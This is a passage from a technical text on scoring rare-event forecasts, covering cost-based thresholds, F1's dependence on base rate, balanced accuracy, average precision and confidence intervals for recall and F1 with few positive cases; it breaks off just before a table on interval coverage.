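The best threshold for predicting an event depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad, a forecaster with good probabilities minimises its expected loss by predicting the event whenever its probability exceeds 1/(k + 1), which is about 9% when k is 10. Model A's total loss, measured in false alarms, is 4k + 14 at its original threshold and 2k + 60 at the lower one, so the lower threshold is better only if k is above 23. Model B's loss is 2k + 14, which is less than either at any k.

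A lower threshold therefore makes sense for uses where missing an event is worse than raising a false alarm, but that doesn't justify comparing models by recall alone. Recall doesn't penalize false alarms, so no model can score higher than one that always predicts yes.

Berk and Sorenson (2019) built a forecast around such a cost ratio in *An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events*. They used 2013 police records of intimate partner violence in a large US city, covering 22,449 perpetrators. They tried to predict from each perpetrator's first recorded incident whether that person would injure a partner in a later incident that year. About 5% of the perpetrators did.

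They first fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes/no outcomes. It gave nobody a probability above 27%, so at a 50% threshold it predicted no injuries. They then used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, and weighted the data so that a miss counted 10 times as much as a false alarm. These were the results on 2,449 perpetrators kept aside for testing:

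| | Predicted no injury | Predicted injury |
|---|---|---|
| No later injury | 1,542 | 763 |
| Later injury | 77 | 67 |

The model flagged 830 people, a third of the total, and 92% of them did not go on to injure a partner in a recorded incident that year. Despite the many false alarms, it missed about half of the people who did. Berk and Sorenson put the miss rate at 47%, but their counts give 53% (77 of 144), and 47% is the recall, so they may have swapped the two figures. Flagging 830 people at random would have found about 49 of the 144, compared with the model's 67.

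The counts also show whether the forecasts were worth making at different cost ratios. The table gives total costs, with each false alarm costing 1.

| Rule | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 15 | Miss costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model | 1,533 | 1,918 | 2,688 |
| Never predict injury | 1,440 | 2,160 | 3,600 |
| Always predict injury | 2,305 | 2,305 | 2,305 |

Berk and Sorenson built the model to count a miss as 10 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, its weighted error total is higher than that of never predicting an injury. If the hits and misses in their table should be swapped, the model's total is 1,433, practically the same as for never predicting one. With the counts as printed, the model has the lowest total of the three rules only if a miss counts between about 11 and 20 times as much as a false alarm.

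Berk and Sorenson judged the target met because the model made about 10 false alarms for every miss (763 to 77). That ratio does not guarantee that the errors do the least total harm. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth flagging people whose risk exceeds 9%, and only 8% of those flagged had a later injury. Berk and Sorenson describe the ratio as a placeholder for one that the people using the forecasts would have to set, and their main aim was to study the characteristics of very dangerous offenders.

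They also warn against expecting weights to solve the problem of rare events. Doubling the weight of 50 rare events is the same as counting each twice, and "no new information is being added".

### Comparing models at equal false-alarm rates

A fair comparison of recall holds the false-alarm rate constant, which removes any gain that came only from a lower threshold. If both models produce probabilities, testers choose a false-alarm rate that users could tolerate, set each model's threshold to match it and compare the recalls. They can repeat this for several rates or plot recall against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds, which gives the ROC curve. Model A's two thresholds give two points on the same curve.

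Berk and Sorenson report no such comparison. They call the boosted model's recall a dramatic improvement on the logistic regression, but the logistic regression used no cost weighting and a 50% threshold. With a lower threshold, it could also have flagged a third of the perpetrators, and it might have found nearly as many of the 144 cases. Without its recall when it flags that many, we can't tell how much boosting contributed.

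Some models, such as MIRAI's agents, give only yes/no answers, so testers cannot adjust their thresholds afterwards. But testers can still check whether a rival does better than the original model would with some of its no answers changed to yes at random. Suppose model C has 7 hits and 300 false alarms on the running example. Its recall is 0.70, compared with 0.60 for model A. Changing 29% of A's no answers to yes at random would, on average, also give about 300 false alarms and a recall of 0.72, so C's higher recall is not evidence of greater skill.

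The alternative is to score the probabilities themselves. Model A's Brier and log scores are the same at both thresholds. Unlike changing the threshold, resampling changes the probabilities, and these scores can show the harm. With a base rate of 1%, a model that has learned only the proportions in a balanced training set forecasts 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Always forecasting 1% gives 0.0099. But differences between good forecasts of rare events are much smaller. Even always forecasting 0% gives 0.0100, so a Brier score means little without the score of a base-rate forecast to compare it with.

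Model B passes the equal-rate check. It has two more hits than A and the same 14 false alarms, so its higher recall does not come from raising more false alarms.

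## F1, and how it depends on how common the category is

Unlike recall, F1 penalises false alarms, but it has the weakness of depending on the base rate. A model with the same recall and false-alarm rate on two categories can have an F1 of 0.69 on the more common one and 0.08 on the rarer one.

### F1 from recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate

Suppose a model makes n forecasts for an event with base rate p, and has recall r and false-alarm rate f. There are pn positive cases. The model predicts rpn of them and misses (1 − r)pn. On the (1 − p)n occasions without the event, it raises f(1 − p)n false alarms. Putting these counts into F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) and cancelling n gives

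F1 = 2pr / (pr + p + (1 − p)f)

Model A has r = 0.60 and f = 14/990, or about 1.4%. The table shows the results per 100,000 forecasts as the event becomes rarer, with r and f held fixed.

| Base rate | Events | Hits | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 30,000 | 707 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,273 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
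| 0.1% | 100 | 60 | 1,413 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 6 | 1,414 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

As the base rate falls below 10%, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because most occasions are already negative, while the number of hits falls in proportion to the number of events. With a recall of 0.60, F1 cannot exceed 0.75 at any base rate, and it falls to half that at a base rate of about 0.9%. For very rare events, F1 is almost proportional to the base rate.

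Small changes in the base rate also affect F1. If the event occurred 17 times in 1,000 occasions instead of 10, Model A's F1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.50, which is B's score. Someone comparing A's scores in two such years would see this gain even though A's recall and false-alarm rate had not changed.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, calculate the same effect for a model with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 10%. As the base rate falls from 50% to 0.1%, F1 falls from 0.842 to 0.016 and precision from 0.889 to 0.008, while accuracy rises from 0.850 to 0.900. They do not estimate how often the effect misleads readers of published studies. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a milder example, in which having 19 times as many negative cases lowers F1 from 79.1% to 55.7%.

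The formula also predicts scores on new data. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, trained a logistic regression on simulated data and tested it on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases. He used its recall and false-alarm rate from that test to calculate what its precision should be with one positive case for every ten negative ones. The calculation closely matched the results of a test on 500 positive and 5,000 negative cases.

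In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, F1 is not robust to changes in the base rate, even when recall and the false-alarm rate are. A change in F1 between two periods is therefore weak evidence about a model's robustness until we adjust for the change in base rate.

However, recall and the false-alarm rate do not always stay fixed. In the border-clash example, the additional clashes were of a new kind, and B's recall fell. Retraining can also change the rates. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, made 156 versions of a dataset on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with reoffending rates from 8% to 83%. F1 and recall both rose with the base rate for all five kinds of model tested, and recall was almost zero at the lowest base rate. This is probably because a model trained on data with few reoffenders seldom gives anyone a probability above 50%, the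 threshold used throughout. Rarity therefore lowered F1 both directly and by reducing recall.

### The always-yes forecaster

A forecaster that predicts the event every time has a recall of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1. Its F1 is

2p / (p + p + 1 − p) = 2p / (1 + p)

| Base rate | Always-yes F1 | Model A's F1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.743 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.400 | 0.731 | 1.8 |
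| 10% | 0.182 | 0.695 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.642 | 6.7 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.400 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.076 | 38 |

At a base rate of 25%, an F1 of 0.40 shows no skill, because a forecaster who always says yes gets the same score. At 1%, it is 20 times the always-yes score and shows considerable skill. Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, ask what an F1 of 0.8 means without a baseline. If the event happens on two-thirds of occasions, that score shows no skill either, because always saying yes also gets 0.8.

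Random guessing is an easier baseline to beat than always saying yes. Flach and Kull point out in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that, at a base rate of p, a forecaster that says yes at random on a share q of occasions has an F1 of 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q and so is highest when q is 1. At a base rate of 1%, saying yes at random on 2% of occasions, about as often as model A does, gives an F1 of 0.013.

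The ratio of a model's F1 to the always-yes score still depends on the base rate. Model A's ratio rises from 1.1 to 38 down the table, although its recall and false-alarm rate are the same in every row. Forecasts can also have a high ratio without being useful. At a base rate of 0.1%, A scores 38 times as high as the always-yes forecaster, but 96% of its alarms are false.

Flach and Kull propose a different rescaling, (F1 − p)/((1 − p)F1), which gives a perfect model 1 and the always-yes forecaster 0.5. For rare events, it gives good and mediocre models nearly the same score. In the running example, model B gets 0.990, model A 0.985, and A at its lower threshold 0.961. Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, likewise find that the area under a curve of such rescaled scores "becomes hardly usable" when the classes are extremely imbalanced.

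### The threshold that maximises F1

F1 also depends on the threshold. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) showed that when a model's probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold is half of the highest F1 the model can achieve. Calibrated means that events given a 30% chance, for example, happen 30% of the time.

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of yes answers plus the number of positive cases. Changing a no to a yes on a case that has probability s of being positive adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2s to the numerator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1, so adding yes answers helps until s falls to half of F1.

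If 0.40 is the best F1 that model A can achieve and its probabilities are calibrated, its best threshold is 20%. A's F1 fell at its lower threshold because the 48 yes answers it added there were right 4% of the time, far below 20%.

This rule ignores how harmful a miss is. A threshold of 20% minimises expected loss if a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm. For model B, with an F1 of 0.50, the threshold would be 25%, which is right if a miss is 3 times as bad. For model A at a base rate of 0.1%, a miss would have to be about 25 times as bad. Choosing thresholds by F1 therefore makes the assumed harm of a miss, relative to a false alarm, depend on the model's score and the event's rarity.

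Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing a threshold for the same model. In one scenario, they treated a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold with the highest F1 (0.738) also had the highest cost, 473.5 per 1,000 cases. A threshold chosen to keep recall at 0.95 or above had an F1 of 0.515 and a cost of 274.0.

### Uninformative models and macro-F1

Lipton and colleagues also considered a model that cannot distinguish between occasions and gives each the same probability, the base rate p. It maximises its expected F1 by always predicting yes. This fits the half-of-F1 rule, because half of the always-yes F1 is p/(1 + p), which is slightly less than p, so every occasion's probability is above the threshold.

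If a model predicted a single rare category far too often, its F1 would be so low that nobody would use it. With many categories, a model can do this for a few of them and still have a good macro-F1. Lipton and colleagues found this when they trained a model to assign 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. To speed up training, they compressed the text, which can lose the rare words that identify rare subjects. They then set a threshold for each term to maximise macro-F1. The model assigned "Platypus" and several other very rare terms to more than a third of the test articles. Its F1 was 0.0005 for "Platypus" and 0.92 for "Humans".

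An event-forecasting model tuned in the same way might predict curfews on a third of all days. Its recall on curfews would probably look fairly good, and its macro-F1 would be slightly higher than if it never predicted one. Rare categories also leave more room for gains in a macro average, because always predicting "yes" for them gives such a low F1.

Testers usually choose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on past data, which is unreliable for rare events. Suppose an uninformative model predicts yes once in the running example and happens to be right. Its F1 is 2/(1 + 10) = 0.18, about nine times the score for always predicting yes. According to Lipton and colleagues, such lucky hits can distort the choice of threshold until the number of forecasts exceeds roughly (1 − p)/p², which is 9,900 at a base rate of 1%.

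### F1 at a fixed base rate

One way to compare F1 scores across periods or categories is to convert them to the same base rate. Siblini et al. recommend this for F1 and related scores, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling the behaviour of language models, derives a "calibrated F1" of this kind. Testers measure recall and the false-alarm rate, then put them into the F1 formula with a reference base rate instead of the actual one.

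Suppose that in a second year the event occurs 30 times in 1,000 occasions, and model A has 18 hits, 12 misses and 14 false alarms. Its F1 has risen from 0.40 to 0.58 entirely because the base rate is higher. Its recall is still 0.60 and its false-alarm rate is 14/970, and at a base rate of 1% those two rates would give an F1 of 0.40.

No test was run at the reference base rate, so the converted score assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate would be the same there. Whether they would is part of what a robustness test is supposed to find out. The choice of reference rate can also change which of two models scores higher.

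### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Other scores do not use the base rate. Youden's J is recall minus the false-alarm rate, r − f. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negative cases the model got right. It equals (J + 1)/2, so the two scores always rank models in the same order. A forecaster that always gives the same answer has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50 at any base rate. In Baygin and colleagues' example, balanced accuracy stayed at 0.850 while F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016.

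Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using these scores to choose LLM judges, which are language models that label other models' responses, for instance as violating a safety policy. The labels are used to find out which model violates the policy more often. If a model's true violation rate is x, the judge will report a rate of rx + f(1 − x). The reported difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by r − f, which is J, so J measures how much of the difference the judge preserves. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by highest balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for F1.

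This argument is good when the goal is to estimate how common something is. But event forecasts are often used to prompt a response to each alarm, and then the number of false alarms matters more. One of Collot and colleagues' examples shows the difference. Two judges labelled the same 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | J | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
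| Sensitive judge | 63 | 20 | 133 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Cautious judge | 47 | 36 | 69 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Collot and colleagues call the sensitive judge the correct choice. It found 16 more violations than the other judge but also raised 64 more false alarms, so for someone who has to deal with each alarm, it is better only if a miss is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Which judge has the higher F1 depends on how common violations are. With the same recalls and false-alarm rates, the sensitive judge would have the higher F1 if violations made up more than about 11.5% of the responses.

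J also has a built-in weighting of misses against false alarms. Each extra miss lowers J by 1 divided by the number of positive cases, and each extra false alarm lowers it by 1 divided by the number of negative cases. A miss therefore counts 11 times as much as a false alarm in the judges' test and 99 times as much in the running example. At a base rate of 0.01%, it would count 9,999 times as much. This is why model A's J rises from 0.59 to 0.74 at its lower threshold, even though lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 23 times as bad as a false alarm.

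Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision, and advise looking at the full confusion table. Their argument also depends on a judge's error rates being the same for every model it assesses. This is a claim about robustness, which balanced accuracy on one test set cannot establish.

### Average precision and the base rate

Average precision does not require a threshold. Testers rank all occasions from the highest probability to the lowest, calculate the precision at each positive case, and average the results. The score is higher when the events rank near the top, with few false alarms above them.

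Average precision depends on the base rate. Baygin and colleagues gave 100 positive cases somewhat higher scores than 100 negative ones, then repeated each negative case 99 times, which lowered the base rate from 50% to 1%. Average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, stayed at 0.866.

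A reader therefore needs the base rate next to the score. In this example, average precision was 1.8 times the base rate in the balanced data and 35 times in the imbalanced data, although the model separated the two groups equally well. As with F1, both the raw score and its ratio to the baseline change with the base rate.

With few positive cases, the baseline is also higher than the base rate, because a random ranking sometimes puts an event near the top. Baygin and colleagues found an expected average precision of 0.011 for random rankings of their data, which had a 1% base rate. In the running example, with only 10 positive cases among 1,000 occasions, it is 0.016, or 64% above the base rate.

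Researchers disagree about whether a score for rare events should reflect the base rate. Li found that the area under the ROC curve ranked models more consistently across base rates than the other scores tested, and treats this as a reason to use it. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) argues that political scientists should use precision and recall for rare events such as wars. Of more than a million wars that could have broken out between pairs of states since 1816, fewer than 1,000 did. With so many negative cases, a false-alarm rate that looks tiny on an ROC curve can produce far more false alarms than hits. The ROC area is better for checking whether a model's ranking ability has changed between periods, and average precision is better for judging whether people could act on its highest-ranked cases.

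Average precision also does not measure performance at the threshold users apply, and testers cannot calculate it properly for models that give only yes/no answers, such as MIRAI's agents. Flach and Kull object to taking an ordinary average of precision values, and show that the area under a precision–recall curve can favour a model whose expected F1 is lower.

### Rare-event-stable metrics

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, proposes a family of scores designed for very rare events. The main one is

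r / (αf + 1 − α)

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much false alarms matter. The always-yes forecaster scores 1 for any α. The formula does not contain the base rate, so if a model's recall and false-alarm rate stay fixed when the base rate changes, its score and best threshold do too. Nikolopoulos calls such scores rare-event-stable.

The table shows several scores for the running example, then for model A at a base rate of 0.01%. The rare-event-stable score uses α = 0.5.

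| | F1 | J | Rare-event-stable score | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B, base rate 1% | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 1.8 |
| Model A, base rate 1% | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 2.3 |
| Model A, lower threshold, base rate 1% | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.51 | 7.5 |
| Model A, base rate 0.01% | 0.008 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 236 |

Model A's rare-event-stable score is the same whether it raises 2.3 false alarms per hit or 236. The stability that Nikolopoulos wants comes from leaving out the base rate, which determines what share of alarms are false. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes how false alarms waste money and staff time and may lead people who receive too many of them to ignore the true ones. Unlike the rare-event-stable score, F1 falls when the share of false alarms rises, so part of its dependence on the base rate is useful information.

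Nikolopoulos replies that in many high-stakes settings, the harm from missing an event grows as the event becomes rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/p, where p is the base rate. With recall r, the expected loss per forecast from misses is p(1 − r) times the harm from a miss. If that harm is c/p, the loss is c(1 − r), which does not depend on the base rate. Suppose missing an event with a base rate of 1% is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing one with a base rate of 0.01% would then be 1,000 times as bad, and 236 false alarms per hit would be acceptable.

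The reply is plausible for some of his examples, such as the collapse of a financial system. But he supports it with examples rather than measurements of harm, and it does not hold for event categories in general. How rare a category is depends partly on how finely coders divide events. If they split administrative sanctions into ten equally common types, each type would be a tenth as common as the original category, but missing a sanction would not be ten times as bad.

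In his test on real data, Nikolopoulos used a model that predicted loan defaults for 45,000 borrowers, 6.6% of whom defaulted, and then removed defaulters at random until the rate was 0.1%. The threshold with the highest F1 rose from 16% to 71% as defaults became rarer. He considers a cut-off of 70% implausible for screening borrowers. But he kept the original probabilities after removing 98.6% of the defaulters, so they were now much too high. If they were calibrated to begin with, a borrower with a stated probability of 71% had a true risk of about 3% in the reduced data. Much of the rise in the threshold therefore arose because he had not recalculated the probabilities.

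The best thresholds under his own score averaged between 1% and 4%, depending on α. These are below the original default rate of 6.6%, so they would flag some borrowers whom the model rated safer than average. In the data with a 0.1% default rate, a stated probability of 4% corresponds to a true risk of about 1 in 1,700.

These thresholds were also not clearly more stable. Relative to their average, they varied by 35% to 52%, compared with 34% for F1 and 26% for balanced accuracy. Nikolopoulos still recommends them as stable because they stayed within a narrow absolute range, at most 16 percentage points wide, compared with 55 for F1. How steady this keeps the number of alarms depends on how many borrowers have probabilities within that range, and many probably do when the average is 6.6%.

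He presents the scores as a way to set alarm thresholds, alongside proper scoring rules for choosing and calibrating the model. To set a threshold, someone who knows how bad a miss is can calculate the total harm directly from the hits, misses and false alarms, at the base rate where the model will be used.

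## Sampling error in categories with few positive cases

The argument's second premise is that B's lead over A is not due to chance. B leads by two hits in a test with ten events. Another test of A on 1,000 similar occasions might well produce 5 or 8 hits instead of 6, even if neither the model nor the world had changed. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. A model's true recall is the share of events it would predict over an unlimited number of similar ones, and its recall in a test is an estimate of that share.

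### The number of positive cases

In a category with three positive cases, measured recall can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A model with a true recall of 0.60 scores 0 in 6% of tests, 1/3 in 29%, 2/3 in 43% and 1 in 22%.

With ten positive cases, each hit changes recall by 0.10, and chance can easily produce a lead of two hits. If models A and B both had a true recall of 0.70 and made their errors independently, one would lead the other by at least two hits in 46% of tests.

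A larger test set makes the estimate of recall more certain only if it contains more events. Adding 99,000 occasions on which nothing happened would greatly improve the estimate of the false-alarm rate but leave the estimate of recall as uncertain as before. Discarding 980 of the 990 negative cases to get a balanced test would not help either. In *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?*, Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) respond to the long debate over which score best suits imbalanced data by arguing that the absolute number of cases in a category limits how certain we can be about it, and that no choice of score can make up for a shortage. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large study of how well error margins work in that field, likewise traces most of their failures in classification to class imbalance, and warns that rare disease types can remain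 hard to assess even in large datasets.

### Exact intervals for recall

A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with a result. The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, is calculated directly from the probability of each number of hits. For model A's 6 hits out of 10, the lower limit is 0.26, the true recall at which 6 or more hits would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is 0.88, the true recall at which 6 or fewer hits would have a probability of 2.5%. For 3 hits out of 3, the lower limit is the cube root of 0.025, or 0.29, and the upper limit is 1.

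The table compares exact intervals with two common alternatives.

| Hits | Recall | Exact | Wilson | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.29 to 1 | 0.44 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 6 of 10 (model A) | 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.88 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| 8 of 10 (model B) | 0.80 | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.70 |

Ten times as many events make the interval about a third as wide.

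The textbook normal interval is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the recall and n is the number of positive cases. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. With few events, the formula can give absurd results. After 3 hits out of 3, the interval has zero width, and for model B it includes recalls above 1. The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve, but it calculates the spread from each candidate value of the true recall rather than from the observed recall. The effect is similar to adding two imaginary hits and two imaginary misses to the data.

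A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The share of tests in which it does is its coverage, which researchers measure by simulating tests with a known true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, did this for evaluations of language models, which increasingly use small, specialised sets of questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution had only 92.5% coverage, and they did worse with fewer questions. Wilson intervals had close to 95% coverage at every size.

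Bayesian intervals also did well. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of which true values were plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. With a prior that makes all recalls from 0 to 1 equally likely, model A's interval is 0.31 to 0.83. Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation favours this method because it drew the true rates from the same distribution as the prior. When they drew the rates from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide at small sample sizes, which is safer than being too narrow.

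Averaging over all true rates also hides the worst cases. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated a model with a true recall of 0.95 and only 10 positive cases. The normal interval contained the true value in 40% of tests, because such a model gets all ten right 60% of the time. The interval then shrinks to a single point at 1, which excludes the true recall of 0.95.

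Researchers disagree about whether to use exact intervals routinely. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact ones are usually wider than necessary. Anglin considers both exact and Wilson intervals reasonable, but her default is the Agresti-Coull interval, a simplified version of Wilson's. In her simulations, Wilson coverage fell to 89% in the worst case, which had 11 positive cases and a true recall of 0.95. Exact intervals guarantee at least 95% coverage if the cases are independent, so they are the better choice when overconfidence would do more harm than a wide interval.

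Lovell and colleagues calculate the probability of each possible result in a further test, which an interval for the true recall doesn't directly give. Their method allows for both uncertainty about the true recall and luck in the new test. For model A, with a uniform prior, it gives a 96% chance of between 2 and 9 hits on the next ten events. The chance of 8 or more is 22%, so A could easily match B's score without improving.

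### Testing two models on the same events

The exact intervals for A and B mostly overlap, but that alone does not settle the comparison. Each interval allows for the ten events having been unusually easy or hard to predict. Both models were tested on the same ten events, so much of that luck cancels out when we compare them.

Suppose model D catches 2 of 10 events, and model B catches those 2 and 6 others. The confidence intervals for their recall overlap (0.03 to 0.56 for D and 0.44 to 0.97 for B), but the evidence that B has the higher recall is still fairly strong.

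McNemar's test measures that evidence. It uses only the events that one model caught and the other missed, because the rest don't help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For B and D, it is the probability that all six disagreements favour the same model, 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03, which is below the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

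If B caught all of A's hits plus two more, there are two disagreements, and the p-value is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, the lowest that two disagreements can give. If B missed one or two of A's hits, it must have caught three or four of A's misses, and the p-value rises to 0.63 or 0.69. So a reader who knows only that the scores were 6 and 8 out of 10 can tell that the difference is not significant.

| Extra hits for the better model | Hits lost | Exact p-value |
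|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.04 |

For the p-value to fall below 0.05, a model must catch at least six events that Model A missed, even if it misses none that Model A caught. Model A missed only four of the ten events, so the test was too small to show a significant improvement in recall, even for a model that caught all ten.

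The exact test is cautious because, with so few disagreements, the p-value can take only a few values. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.25 for A and B, and makes five extra hits with none lost enough for significance. Even a perfect model would not differ significantly from A, though, since its mid-p value would be 0.06. The more familiar chi-squared version relies on a large-sample approximation and gives A and B a p-value of 0.16, much lower than the exact 0.5. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches from chi-squared to mid-p when two models disagree on fewer than 20 cases.

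A p-value of 0.5 does not mean that the models are equally good. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods can give the probability that one model is better, which is often what readers want to know. With even priors, and treating the two results as independent, there is an 82% probability that B's true recall is higher than A's, so B is the better choice if nothing else distinguishes them.

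### Why F1 needs different methods

Recall's denominator is fixed once we know how many events occurred, but precision's is the number of yes answers, which depends on the model and would differ in another test. We can still calculate an interval for precision by itself if we treat the number of yes answers as given. For A, which had 6 hits out of 20 yes answers, the exact interval is 0.12 to 0.54.

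F1 combines precision and recall, which both count the same hits. Those hits also appear in the numerator and denominator of F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), so F1 is not an average of separate scores for each occasion, and the formulas for a simple proportion do not apply directly. Combining the lower limits of precision and recall, and then the upper limits, would give a range of 0.16 to 0.67 for model A. This range is wider than necessary because precision and recall are unlikely to both be at the same extreme.

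The delta method estimates the standard error of F1 from how much F1 changes when each count changes slightly. For model A, the denominator of F1 is 12 + 14 + 4 = 30. One more hit would raise F1 by about 2(1 − 0.40)/30 = 0.040, and one more false alarm or miss would lower it by about 0.40/30 = 0.013. Across tests, a count of rare events has a variance roughly equal to the count. The 6 hits therefore contribute 6 × 0.040² = 0.0096 to the variance of F1, and the 18 errors contribute 18 × 0.013² = 0.0032. The standard error is the square root of their sum, √0.0128 = 0.113. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the F1 of 0.40 gives a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.62.

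Bowyer and colleagues give the general formula for the variance:

F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN)

The interval for F1 does not depend on the number of correct negatives, so a larger test set with no more events or alarms would not narrow it. Three-quarters of the uncertainty in A's F1 comes from its six hits.

**The bootstrap** replaces the algebra with repeated sampling. A computer draws 1,000 occasions at random from model A's 1,000, returning each one before drawing the next, so some occasions appear several times and others not at all. It calculates F1 for this new set, repeats the process thousands of times and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining results range from about 0.15 to 0.61.

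The bootstrap can only resample cases that were in the test. If a model had three hits, no misses and no false alarms, every resample containing an event would have an F1 of 1, so the interval would run from 1 to 1. If those three events came from 1,000 occasions, about 5% of resamples would contain no events.

**The Bayesian method** starts with a prior for the true shares of hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats every combination of shares as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding 1 to each of the four counts. The method then draws many sets of shares that are plausible given the data and calculates F1 for each. The middle 95% of those F1 values is the interval, which for Model A is 0.21 to 0.61.

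### Turning F1 into a proportion

Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, use a neat shortcut. They set aside the correct negatives and keep only the occasions on which the event occurred, the model predicted it, or both. Model A has 24 of these relevant occasions (6 + 14 + 4), and 6 of them are hits. The share of hits among them, which they call F*, is a simple proportion, and it determines F1:

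F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*)

Model A's F* is 6/24 = 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.50/1.25 = 0.40, as before. The exact interval for 6 out of 24 is 0.098 to 0.467, and converting both limits with the same formula gives an exact interval for F1 of 0.18 to 0.64. Model B also has 24 relevant occasions, 8 of them hits, and its interval for F1 is 0.27 to 0.71.

The same conversion works for Wilson intervals, and Lam and colleagues call this the Wilson indirect method. Their Wilson direct method applies Wilson's approach directly to F1, which requires solving a fourth-degree equation.

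| Method | 95% interval for model A's F1 |
|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.18 to 0.62 |
| Bootstrap | 0.15 to 0.61 |
| Bayesian | 0.21 to 0.61 |
| Exact, converted from F* | 0.18 to 0.64 |
| Wilson, converted from F* | 0.21 to 0.62 |

All five intervals are at least 0.40 wide and include B's score of 0.50. For model A, the choice of method matters much less than the shortage of events. The choice matters more for extreme results. For a model with three hits and no errors, the delta method and the bootstrap both give an interval of 1 to 1, whereas the converted exact interval is 0.45 to 1.

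None of these intervals is for the difference between two F1 scores, a problem Lam and colleagues leave to later work. One approach is a paired bootstrap, which resamples occasions, keeps both models' answers for each, and calculates the difference in F1 each time. Suppose model B gets all of model A's hits plus two more, and both raise the same 14 false alarms. Neither extra hit appears in 13.5% of resamples, so the models tie in those and the 95% interval for B's lead extends to zero. The lead would be even more uncertain if their false alarms fell on different occasions.

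### Coverage of the F1 intervals

Lam and colleagues tested their methods on 18 combinations of test size and model performance, simulating a million tests for each. The positive class made up 50% or 80% of cases in every combination, but the results are still relevant to rare events because the behaviour of these intervals depends on the number of relevant occasions and the true F1, and barely on the number of correct negatives. One combination is close to model A, with about 21 relevant occasions on average and a true F1 of 0.32. The table also shows the results for a test four times as large.

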